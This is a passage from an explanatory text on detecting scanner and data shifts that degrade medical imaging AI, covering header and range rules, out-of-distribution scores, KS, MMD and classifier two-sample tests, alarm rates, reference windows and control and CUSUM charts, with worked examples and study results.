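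The rule didn't prevent every mix-up. Over 13 weeks, clinicians gave 140 negative ratings to the platform's reports, and 19 of those ratings were for the wrong series or the wrong side of the body. Clinicians rated only 14.9% of reports, so the total number of mix-ups is unknown.

Header rules miss any change that leaves the header fields the same, and the hospital has to decide what to do when a field is empty. If the rules accept only listed software versions, every minor update will stop the model until someone approves the new version. For a model that can change a patient's treatment, a short interruption is probably better than months of untested results. The hospital can also run the model on the new version without using its results in care while staff collect cases for the acceptance test.

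### Schema and range rules

For numbers, codes and text, a schema lists the required columns and the type, unit and allowed categories of each. Range rules add the lowest and highest plausible values. If a laboratory starts reporting glucose in mmol/L, a result of 5 will fail a rule that allows 40 to 600 mg/dL. A language code with unfamiliar capitalization will fail a check against the list of known categories. These checks are quick to run and easy to explain.

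Range checks miss values that are wrong but plausible. A weight of 154 could be that of a 70-kilogram person recorded in pounds, and it would pass a rule allowing 30 to 250 kg. Clalit's new LDH kit also produced plausible results. Noori and colleagues explain that the monitoring software found that drift because it tracked the feature's distribution over many patients.

Very sick patients have extreme results, so narrow limits based on typical patients would reject data from the people who most need a warning. The limits should therefore exclude only values that are physically impossible or almost certainly errors, so that the model still receives unusual but real ones.

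### Measurements of noise and sharpness

A program can measure an image's noise and sharpness from its pixels, as Soliman's four-number fingerprint does, and compare them with the range in the reference set. This can detect a new kernel, dose or reconstruction method even when the header is unchanged. The calculation takes little compute, but choosing the limits takes work because noise also depends on the part of the body and the patient's size. A larger body absorbs more X-rays, so fewer reach the detector and the image is noisier. If the reference set contains few large patients, a noise limit based on it will exclude them disproportionately.

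A fingerprint that separates kernels well on average still misclassifies many single scans. If its scores for soft and sharp kernels followed two normal curves of equal width, Soliman's AUC of 0.95 would put their centres 2.33 standard deviations apart. A limit that falsely rejected 1% of scans with the familiar kernel would catch only half of those with the other one. Noise and sharpness are also poor measures of other changes, such as a new tone curve on an X-ray machine that alters mostly brightness.

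### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual a whole input is compared with the reference set. One common method has a neural network turn each image into a list of features, x, and then computes the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the features in the reference set, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. The method can find odd combinations that separate range rules would accept. Suppose noise and sharpness have a correlation of 0.8 in the reference set. If the reference scans are normally distributed, only 1% of them would have a D² above 9.2. A scan 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures has D² = 2.5, which is ordinary. A scan 1.5 above average on sharpness and 1.5 below on noise has D² = 22.5, even though neither value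 is unusual on its own.

Such a score can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as an image of the wrong body part or an unfamiliar implant. It is much less effective at detecting a slight change that affects every image. For example, suppose the scores follow a normal curve and 1% of reference images exceed the alarm limit. If a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, only 3.4% of its images will exceed the limit.

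The main burden is handling alarms. A department with 300 scans a day would get about three false alarms daily at the 1% limit. Each additional check adds more, and ten independent checks with the same limit would stop nearly 10% of normal scans. The model may still be right when an alarm occurs, since an image can be unusual in ways that don't affect the diagnosis.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) checks single cases differently, by comparing the result of a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain with those of several networks trained to do the same job. If they agree, a radiologist can have more confidence in the product's result, and if they disagree, the case deserves a closer look. The method requires no access to the inside of the product, but it works better with more networks and more training data, which few hospitals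 have. Because it measures doubt about the answer and not whether the image is familiar, it would produce no warning if an unfamiliar scanner misled all the networks in the same way.

### Three CT scans checked by one set of rules

In this invented example, a hospital uses a lung-nodule model that it has tested on two scanner models, X and Y. Three scans arrive on the same morning.

| Rule | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C |
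|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner model is X or Y | X | Y | X |
| Scanner software is 4.1 or 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Kernel is STANDARD | STANDARD | STANDARD | STANDARD |
| Slices are 2 mm or thinner | 5 mm (fails) | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Air outside the body measures −1,020 to −980 HU | −1,001 | −998 | −1,000 |
| Noise in soft tissue is 10 to 25 HU | 12 | 34 (fails) | 11 |
| Sharpness index is 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
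| Action | Do not run the model | Hold for review | Run the model |

Scan A fails the header check because its slices are too thick, so the software searches the same examination for a version with thinner slices. If there is none, a radiologist reads the scan without the model and sees a message giving the reason.

Every header value of scan B is acceptable, but the image is too noisy. The patient may be large, or someone may have selected a lower dose. A technologist can find out which by checking the dose record and the next few scans from the same machine. If only this scan is noisy, its result should be treated with caution, but several noisy scans in a row would suggest that the protocol has changed.

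Scan C passes, although its processing is new. The night before, the hospital installed a separate program that removes noise from finished images and copies the scanner's header unchanged. Scans from this scanner usually have a noise level of about 18 HU. Scan C has 11, which is within the limits because scans of some slim patients have always been that clear. Raising the lower limit to 15 would catch scan C but would also reject those patients' scans. The hospital could have learned of the change from advance notice or from a phantom scan that went through the new program. Without either, it would need to look at many scans together, since an average of 11 HU over 50 patients would be far below the usual 18.

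### The ACR–SIIM practice parameter

In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a guideline for imaging AI that the college wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). According to the announcement (ACR, 2026), practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools with versions and intended uses, test each tool locally before deployment, monitor its performance for drift and safety problems, and define rules for stopping it. A practice that does so can earn a quality designation from the college. The guideline is educational and does not set a legal standard.

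The text that ACR put to its council says that acceptance tests for models that read images should use local data from a variety of manufacturers, scanner models and protocols, and a range of image quality, including low-dose images where relevant. The practice should agree on acceptable performance beforehand. Medical physicists should help to verify the inputs and assess how changes to hardware or protocols affect the AI. AI suppliers should announce new versions before installing them, and the text encourages them to give the reason whenever their software rejects an image. Once a model is in use, the practice should monitor accuracy, calibration, drift, results in subgroups and whether the right images reach the model.

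These requests match most of the procedure above, but they leave some gaps. The inventory describes the AI tools, so a practice could complete it without listing the software on its scanners. The acceptance test covers a model's initial performance, and the text has no rule for repeating the test after a scanner upgrade. The text also defines drift as a gradual decline in performance, but the Aberdeen upgrade changed a unit's images all at once.

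### Assess-AI and what reports can't show

The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares the results of imaging AI with radiologists' reports. Participating sites submit AI results, report texts with identifying details removed, patient demographics and information about each examination. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model reads each report and answers a set question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and sites can compare their figures with national ones. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations. The registry had enrolled 26 health systems with 171 facilities by June 2026, according to AuntMinnie's conference report *SIIM*.

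The registry's great advantage is that reports are available far sooner than biopsy results or years of follow-up. Soliman objects that we can't tell from a change in agreement what caused it. If agreement falls from 94% to 90%, the scanner may have changed, but so may the patients or the way radiologists write their reports. Soliman argues that headers don't solve this problem, because the evidence of a change may exist only in the pixels.

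The objection holds for changes that the header doesn't record, but not always for those it does. ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) includes fields for the scanner's make, model, software version, slice thickness and kernel. Coombs and colleagues describe how a site could trace a drop in agreement to a scanner upgrade by filtering its results by scanner and software version. That would have worked in Aberdeen, where the version number changed, but it would not work for scan C, and the specification includes no measurements of noise or sharpness that could help there. The scanner fields are also optional, so a site that leaves them empty can't filter its results this way.

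A serious loss of sensitivity can also have little effect on overall agreement when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and the AI finds 18 of them before a scanner change but only 12 afterward. Missed bleeds rise from two to eight, but overall agreement falls by only 0.6 percentage points because the AI disagrees with just six more reports.

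## Comparing batches of inputs with a reference set

To catch a change like the one behind scan C, a hospital has to look at many cases together. A two-sample test measures how far a recent batch of cases differs from the reference set, and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Guan and colleagues write the two possibilities as

H₀: P₁(X) = P₂(X)

H₁: P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)

where P₁ and P₂ are the distributions behind the two batches. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if H₀ is true. A hospital that treats every p-value below 5% as a shift will get a false alarm from about 5% of unchanged batches. A high p-value doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since the batch may simply be too small.

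*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the procedure that most later work on images follows. The procedure reduces each image to a few numbers and then applies a standard test to them. None of the three tests in common use needs diagnoses for the new cases, so a hospital can run them as soon as the images arrive.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on scores

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two lists of single numbers. Applied to a model's scores, it is an output-based test. For each possible score t, let F_ref(t) be the share of reference cases that score t or lower, and F_new(t) the same share among the new cases. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

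D = max |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|

Even two batches from one distribution will show some gap. With n reference cases and m new ones, D exceeds the following critical distance in roughly a share α of comparisons when nothing has changed:

D_crit = √(½ ln(2/α)) × √((n + m) / (n × m))

For 2,000 reference cases, 250 new cases and α = 5%, the critical distance is 1.358 × 0.0671 = 0.091. Suppose 62% of the reference cases score 0.30 or lower but only 52% of the new ones do, and the gap is no larger at any other score. Then D is 0.10, which exceeds 0.091, so the test signals a shift.

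A model that sorts cases into several classes outputs a score for each class, and each score needs its own test. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 23% of unchanged batches (1 − 0.95⁵). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each of the five uses a 1% level. This raises the critical distance to 0.109, so a gap of 0.10 is no longer significant.

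| Reference cases | New cases | Critical distance, one test at 5% | Critical distance, five tests at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 20,000 | 250 | 0.086 | 0.104 |

Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because it keeps false alarms below 5% however the tests are related. It also lowers sensitivity, particularly when the scores are closely related, as class probabilities are because they add up to 1. The last row of the table shows that a much larger reference set helps very little if the new batch stays small.

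The test also has trouble detecting changes that affect few cases. If a change affects only a share s of the new cases, the true gap can't exceed s. The KS test works on any single number, so Clalit could have applied it to the LDH values themselves. In the example where 8% of patients get a result from the new kit each month, the true gap after one month is at most 0.08, even if the two kits' results don't overlap. A test on 250 patients would usually miss it.

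The same limit makes scores a poor guide to missed cases of a rare disease. Screening found cancer in about 8 in 1,000 women in the Aberdeen study. If the upgrade had made Mia miss all of these cancers and left all other scores unchanged, the distribution of scores would have moved by no more than 0.008. The real upgrade was much easier to detect because it raised Mia's monthly recall rate from at most 13.2% to at least 23.8%, a gap of at least 0.106. A KS test on 250 women from an upgraded unit would probably have detected it.

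### Maximum mean discrepancy on features

Images can change in ways that barely affect a model's scores. A feature-based test uses an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for two similar lists and close to 0 for very different ones. Roschewitz and colleagues use

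k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two lists, and σ, which they set to the median distance between the images, controls how quickly similarity fades. If the reference images have features x₁ to xₙ and the new ones y₁ to yₘ, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. It is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution and rises when images resemble those in their own set more than those in the other.

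MMD has no simple table of critical values, so researchers get the p-value from a permutation test. They pool all the images, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate MMD². If the batches are alike, the original split should give a value similar to those from random splits. The smallest possible example has two reference images with single-feature values of 0 and 1, and two new images with values of 2 and 3. With σ = 1, the three ways to divide the four images into pairs give these results.

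| Division | Similarity within first pair | Similarity within second pair | Average similarity between pairs | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2, 3 (the true one) | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.8 |
| 0, 2 and 1, 3 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.6 |
| 0, 3 and 1, 2 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.1 |

The true division has the highest value, but a random division would match it one time in three, so p is 1/3. Four images can never show a shift, because p can't be any lower. Realistic batches have far too many divisions to try them all, so a program tries a random sample. If 12 of 1,000 random divisions have a value at least as high as the true division's, p is (12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or 1.3%.

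Permutation also suits the KS test when batches are small. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), a simulation with a separate monitor at each hospital, uses 1,000 resamples instead of the standard formula, partly because real cases are rarely independent of each other. But shuffling alone doesn't solve this problem. A mammography exam has four images of the same woman, and shuffling them separately treats 1,000 images from 250 women as 1,000 independent cases. In the KS formula with 1,000 reference exams, that mistake would reduce the critical distance from 0.096 to 0.048. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore keep the four images together when they shuffle.

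### A classifier that separates old from new

The third test trains a classifier to tell reference cases from recent ones. If both batches come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen. Rabanser and colleagues train the classifier on half of each batch and count its correct answers on the other half. With 125 reference and 125 recent cases held back, guessing gets 125 right on average, and 139 or more right less than 5% of the time.

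This test can learn which differences to look for, whereas the KS and MMD tests use scores or features fixed beforehand. The images that the classifier most confidently labels as new also tend to be typical of the change, so an investigator can examine them. The main disadvantage is that the test requires training another network for every batch, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical for continuous monitoring. It also uses part of the new batch for training.

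### Results on small pictures and retinal photographs

Rabanser and colleagues tried the tests on two standard image collections, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They altered the images with noise, rotation and other distortions, or removed part of one class. The table shows the share of all simulated shifts that each test detected. The MMD row uses features from an untrained network, which worked best of the feature sets they tried with that test.

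| Test | 100 new images | 500 new images | 1,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's scores | 47% | 65% | 70% |
| MMD on features | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| Classifier | 21% | 42% | 51% |

The KS test on scores performed best, although it is the simplest of the three methods and needs no extra network. Detection depended heavily on the share of images that had changed. With 100 new images, the KS test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one in ten. Even with 10,000 images, it detected slight noise only 10% of the time.

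In one case, the tests unexpectedly signalled a shift between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which were supposed to be a random split. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right on average. The difference was real but did not harm the model.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, applied the comparison to medicine. They used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients from several Californian hospitals and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. To simulate a shift, they restricted the new batch to one subgroup, such as photographs of merely adequate quality, patients with other eye diseases, or women.

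The classifier did best overall. Trained on 500 reference images and 500 new ones, it detected the shifts in image quality and in other eye diseases every time in batches of 500. A change to only female patients was far harder to detect, because people can't see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. Only the classifier found it, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. KS tests on the model's five scores matched the classifier for other eye diseases, which plausibly affect the grades, but were weaker for most other shifts. When the new photographs were too poor to interpret, every test detected the shift with small batches.

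MMD did worst on image quality, the study's closest match to an acquisition shift. Koch and colleagues shrank the images for MMD from 512 × 512 pixels to 96 × 96 because comparing every pair of large images took too much memory. They also gave the classifier the small images to see whether resolution explained the result.

| Test, after training on 1,000 images | 100 new images | 200 new images | 500 new images |
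|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 512 × 512 pixels | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier, 96 × 96 pixels | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| MMD, 96 × 96 pixels | 15% | 15% | 42% |

Resolution explains some of the gap in small batches, but the classifier also beat MMD on images of the same resolution. Koch and colleagues suspect the cause is how they trained the kernel. It contained a neural network, which they trained on the two batches to make the MMD between them as large as possible, instead of applying a fixed formula to ready-made features. Researchers have much more experience training classifiers than kernels. The low ranking therefore applies to one version of MMD that is hard to train, and MMD may do better with a network that has already learned its features from many other images.

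### Scores for prevalence, features for scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues tested that simpler version in their 2024 paper on identifying shifts. They also used four image collections to separate changes in prevalence from changes in the images.

| Collection | Task of the monitored model | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | Pneumonia | Prevalence, share of women |
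| PadChest (chest X-rays from Spain) | Pneumonia | Prevalence, share of women, mix of two scanners |
| EMBED (US mammograms) | Breast density, in four classes | Mix of densities, mix of six scanners |
| RETINA (three public sets of retinal photographs) | Diabetic retinopathy | Prevalence, mix of the three sets |

The six mammography machines include the two Hologic models discussed earlier, the Selenia Dimensions and the Lorad Selenia, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025).

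For each change, the researchers drew a reference set and a new batch with an altered mix, ran the tests and noted whether they signalled a shift. They repeated this 200 times. The reference set had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams. The new batches had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 exams for mammography. For MMD, the researchers compressed the encoder's features to 32 numbers per image.

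The two kinds of test found different shifts. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues give the detection rates for batches of 1,000 PadChest images:

| Test | Prevalence | Share of women | Scanner mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based (KS) | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Feature-based (MMD) | 65% | 100% | 100% |

An unchanged batch would also give a rate of 5%, so the scores showed no sign of the change in the share of women. The difference between scanners was larger on mammograms than on chest X-rays. With 250 exams, the output-based test detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while the feature-based test detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

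A rise in pneumonia directly raises the share of high pneumonia scores, but it changes the features less because most of an X-ray looks the same with or without pneumonia. A different scanner alters the whole image, but a model that has learned to ignore such differences may give much the same scores as before.

These scanner shifts were also milder than many real ones. In one mammography comparison that Roschewitz and colleagues describe in the 2025 conference version, the most common scanner's share of exams fell from 79% to 55%. Only 24 exams in 100 changed machine, so the true gap in the scores was at most 0.24 and probably much smaller. When a department replaces its only scanner, every exam changes machine. Scores can miss a scanner change, as the 25% figure shows, but they wouldn't necessarily miss three quarters of scanner replacements.

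Running both tests together is the obvious solution, since nobody knows beforehand which kind of shift will occur. The combined test applies the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. For breast density, four of these come from the scores and one from the features. With 1,000 PadChest images, the combined test's detection rate averaged close to 100% across the three changes. The false alarm rate stayed near 5% for most datasets and tests, but was somewhat higher for the output-based test on mammograms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the uneven sizes of the density classes. If their KS tests counted the four images of an exam as separate cases, that would be another likely cause.

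### What self-supervised encoders keep

The success of the feature-based test depended on the encoder. The most convenient choice is the monitored model itself with its last layer removed, but that model was trained to predict pneumonia and may discard information that doesn't help with that task. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels. SimCLR, the method that Roschewitz and colleagues used, trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. The features therefore have to capture many properties that distinguish one image from another, which can include traces of the scanner or the patient's sex.

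The difference between self-supervised encoders and those trained with labels was largest for subtle changes. Encoders trained with labels failed to detect a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA collection, even with large batches. Across all the changes in the share of women, self-supervised encoders detected the change an average of 85% of the time with 250 images and 100% of the time with 1,000.

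A self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs did as well on X-rays and mammograms as encoders trained on those types of image, and sometimes better. On retinal photographs, the self-supervised encoders' results didn't differ significantly, even though one was a published model trained on a large set of retinal images. A hospital can therefore download a general encoder instead of training its own.

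One of the paper's reviewers objected that an encoder might fail to represent some changes. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the self-supervised encoders beat the label-trained ones in every image-change scenario they tried, which is good evidence but doesn't settle the question. SimCLR usually makes its altered copies by cropping, blurring and changing colours, so the network learns to treat such changes as unimportant. It might therefore miss a new tone curve or a softer kernel, which resemble those alterations. Before relying on an encoder, a hospital could blur or brighten some stored images and check whether the test detects the change.

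### Putting a name to the shift

An alarm doesn't show what caused it, so Roschewitz and colleagues added a procedure to identify the type of shift. It requires known diagnoses for the reference set but not for the new batch.

The first step is the combined test. If it signals a shift, the program estimates how common the disease is in the new batch. A simple version of the idea uses the 1,000-person table from the beginning, where the model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the model now flags 240 of 1,000 people and the images haven't changed, the prevalence π must satisfy

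0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.24

which gives π = 20%, twice the original figure. The method that Roschewitz and colleagues chose uses the full probabilities instead of a threshold. For each class i, it looks for a ratio wᵢ, the new prevalence divided by the old, such that

P_ref(i) ≈ average over new cases of [ p(i∣x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j∣x) ]

where p(i∣x) is the model's probability for class i. The division reverses the effect of the changed mix, so with the right ratios the new cases average out to the old prevalence.

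The program next resamples the reference set to match the estimate. If the set has 200 people with the disease and 1,800 without, the program could keep all 200 and draw 800 of the others, so that 20% of the adjusted set has the disease. It then repeats the tests against the adjusted set.

| Features after the adjustment | Scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No longer differ | Not needed | Prevalence shift |
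| Still differ | Differed before, no longer differ | Both kinds of shift |
| Still differ | Still differ, or never did | Change in the images only |

With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, the procedure correctly identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time for every collection and degree of change. For prevalence shifts, the average was 85% with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. When both shifts occurred together, the average was 85% with 1,000 images. The conference version, which excludes the RSNA collection, reports similar averages for single causes (91% for prevalence, 87% for changes in scanners or the share of women) but 75% for combined shifts with 500 images.

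Combined shifts are harder to identify because the estimate of prevalence assumes that people with the disease still produce the same range of scores as before. A new scanner can break that assumption. If it raises all the scores so that the model flags 240 people, the calculation still returns a prevalence of 20%. Adjusting the reference set may then make the scores match, and the program would report a rise in disease that never happened. It would still correctly report that the images had changed, because the features would still differ.

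The procedure can detect a "change in the images", but it can't distinguish a new scanner from a new population, since both alter the features. A screening service that starts to invite younger women could get the same result as one that upgrades its software. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding patient and scanner data, and splitting the batch by device and software version would often distinguish the two. The procedure is most useful when the image header doesn't record the change, but in that case it doesn't identify the cause.

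Every shift in the study came from resampling stored images, so the method's accuracy on a real upgrade is untested. One reviewer pointed out that the paper doesn't test whether naming the shift leads to a better correction.

### Encoders, kernels and batch sizes in later comparisons

The encoder matters as much as the test. *HistoFID* (2026) used six encoders to measure the difference between two collections of pathology slides by the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of the features. Each result was divided by a baseline, the distance found within a single collection. The difference was 7 to 8 times the baseline with three encoders and 16 to 17 times with the other three. The baselines themselves varied about thirtyfold between encoders. An alarm limit chosen for one encoder therefore cannot be used with another, and a hospital that updates its encoder has to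 recalculate both the limit and the reference features.

The choice of kernel can also make a test miss drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, added 5 to 20 years to people's ages in a 14-column table of census data. KS tests on the separate columns detected the drift on up to 90% of days, and a simple classifier on up to 46%. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. A change in one column adds little to a distance calculated over all 14. The listed preparation steps also don't include putting the columns on a common scale. Without that step, one column with values in the hundreds of thousands would outweigh a difference of 20 years. For tables such as blood results, separate KS tests are a better starting point, and they show which column has changed.

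Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried much smaller batches. They trained networks to classify aerial scenes, then switched to images from another collection. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on the new images. They tested batches of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved as the batch grew. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is similar to KS but adds up the gaps along the whole curve, did well even with 16 images. But they calculated detection rates from shifted batches only, so a test that raised too many false alarms would also do well.

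They also scored images one at a time, as the out-of-distribution checks described earlier do. These scores separated the two collections with AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Some batch tests detected the same change reliably, so even a small batch can reveal much more than a single image.

Outside medicine, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the same pair of tests to classifiers that screen for unsafe content, with KS on the scores and MMD on the features. Both tests compare recent cases with a frozen reference set. If the reference set were updated with recent data, a slow drift would become part of it and the tests would no longer detect it.

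The p-values don't measure the size of a change. With 100,000 cases on each side, the KS test signals a gap of 0.006, which few hospitals would care about. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) criticises classifier tests for giving a yes-or-no answer without an effect size or a confidence interval. That is a fair criticism of how people often use these tests, but D and the classifier's AUC both measure size, and a report that gives them beside the p-value is much more informative.

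A hospital can measure the size of a shift accurately and still not know how much harm to expect. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared a reference set of tissue images from three hospitals that used one type of scanner with images from two hospitals that used other types. They applied four measures, including MMD and a classifier, to batches of 5,000 images, and all four clearly separated both new hospitals from the reference set. The tumour model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose slightly at the other. By the Mahalanobis distance, the hospital where the AUC rose was about twice as far from the reference set as the one where it fell.

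## Running the tests month after month

A hospital that runs a test at the 5% level every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changes, and has a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. Someone has to investigate each one. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that users must therefore be able to set the rate of false alarms they will accept, a need that most published methods overlook.

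The hospital can apply the Bonferroni correction to all the tests scheduled for the year. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does this for a monitor with fixed review dates and proves that, with enough data at each review, the chance of any false alarm over the whole schedule stays at or below the chosen level. The table assumes that every test uses new cases.

| Schedule | False alarms a year at 5% | Chance of at least one | Level per test that keeps this chance below 5% |
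|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 18 | Almost 100% | 0.014% |
| Weekly | 2.6 | 93% | 0.10% |
| Monthly | 0.6 | 46% | 0.42% |

The stricter significance levels make the tests less sensitive. With 2,000 reference cases and 250 new ones, correcting for daily tests raises the critical distance of the KS test from 0.091 to 0.147.

### Window length

A longer window contains more cases, so chance affects the results less, but it takes longer to fill with cases from after a change. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) chose a 30-day window for an early monitor of image-reading AI. Each day, their program compared the last 30 days of chest X-rays with a fixed reference set. It measured shifts in header fields, image features and the monitored model's scores. It then put these measurements on a common scale, gave more weight to those that had tracked the model's accuracy in earlier data, and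 added them up.

They tested the program on a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When they mixed in side views, which the model had not been trained on, the total fell to about −4 and the model's AUC dropped from above 0.9 to about 0.85. With side views alone, the total was about −8 and the AUC about 0.75. A simple rule that checks image headers would stop such images, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler changes, such as a software upgrade.

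Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a successor to an earlier drift monitor on real drift. They used all 90,581 chest X-ray examinations performed at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021, with the last three months of 2019 as the reference. Massachusetts declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 on 10 March 2020. The monitor failed to flag 27 of the next 30 daily windows, then flagged every window after that. Each window covered 30 days, so ten days after a change it still held 20 days of old cases, which explains most of the delay. The researchers also tried 15-day and 45-day windows. The 15-day window reacted sooner but gave noisier values, and they advise sites with few scans to use longer windows.

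Longer windows still produce false alarms, because trivial differences become statistically significant in a large batch. Merkow and colleagues ran two monitors based on p-values on the same data, and both regularly crossed their alarm thresholds when the researchers saw no substantial shift. The researchers prefer to chart the size of the difference, with a band for its uncertainty. When the test runs daily, two consecutive 30-day windows also share 29 days of cases, so one unusual week can keep an alarm on for a month.

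### A fixed or a rolling reference

Some monitors compare each month with the month before. This rolling reference can miss a slow drift. Suppose a service handles 2,000 cases a month, and its model's recall rate starts at 11% and rises by half a percentage point a month. The standard error of the difference between two months is about one point, so no single comparison would reveal the rise. After a year the rate is 17%, and a fixed reference set in the first month would show a gap of six points.

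A fixed reference goes out of date, however. Patients differ between winter and summer, and a hospital may have tested and approved a new scanner. Merkow and colleagues suggest replacing the reference once an audit has shown that the model performs acceptably on the new data. In their example, a reference from late 2020 brought the drift measure back within its normal range. This was almost certain to happen whether or not the model still worked, because the new reference came from the drifted data, so protecting patients depends on the audit.

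*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* evaluates a reference that starts with data from the model's development and gradually takes in the hospital's own recent scores, but stops updating while the test signals drift. In the simulation, this did better than a fixed reference pooled from all hospitals and slightly worse than a fixed reference specific to each hospital. But the simulated shifts were abrupt, and a drift too slow to trigger the test in any one batch could still enter the reference.

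### Control charts

A control chart plots one figure over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of its normal value. For a recall rate p measured on n cases, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a normal rate of 11% and 400 cases a month, the limits are 6.3% and 15.7%, and about 0.3% of months will fall outside them by chance alone.

A jump to 30% would cross the upper limit in the first month. A rise to 14% would cross it in only about one month in six, because the chart tests each month separately. Extra rules help, such as an alarm after seven consecutive points on the same side of the average, but each one adds false alarms.

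### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive cases, so that many small departures can trigger an alarm together. In this illustration, the normal recall rate is 11% and the hospital wants an alarm if it doubles to 22%. Each case adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of its result at 22% divided by the probability at 11%:

Recalled: ln(0.22 / 0.11) = +0.693

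Not recalled: ln(0.78 / 0.89) = −0.132

The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds at 5.

| Case | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not recalled | 0 |
| 2 | Recalled | 0.693 |
| 3 | Not recalled | 0.561 |
| 4 | Not recalled | 0.429 |
| 5 | Recalled | 1.122 |
| 6 | Recalled | 1.815 |

At the normal rate, the average step is 0.11 × 0.693 − 0.89 × 0.132 = −0.041, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If the rate at one X-ray unit jumps to 30%, the average step on its chart becomes 0.30 × 0.693 − 0.70 × 0.132 = +0.116, and the total reaches 5 after about 43 cases. With no change in the rate, a false alarm would occur roughly once in 5,000 cases. Raising the limit by 0.693 would about double the number of cases between false alarms and delay the alarm at 30% by only six cases.

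A fall in the recall rate needs a separate chart and takes longer to detect. If the hospital tunes this chart to detect a halving of the rate to 5.5%, each recall subtracts 0.693 and each other case adds 0.060. After a real fall to 5.5%, the chart would take about 270 cases to reach the limit.

For a continuous measurement x, such as an image's distance from the reference set, the usual formula is

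S = max(0, S_previous + x − μ − k)

where μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for harmless variation. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, compared this chart with a three-standard-deviation chart of daily averages. Most of them worked at the US Food and Drug Administration. They simulated a clinic that analyses 100 CT slices a day. In the first month up to 1% of the slices were cut in the wrong direction, and in the second month 3% to 5%.

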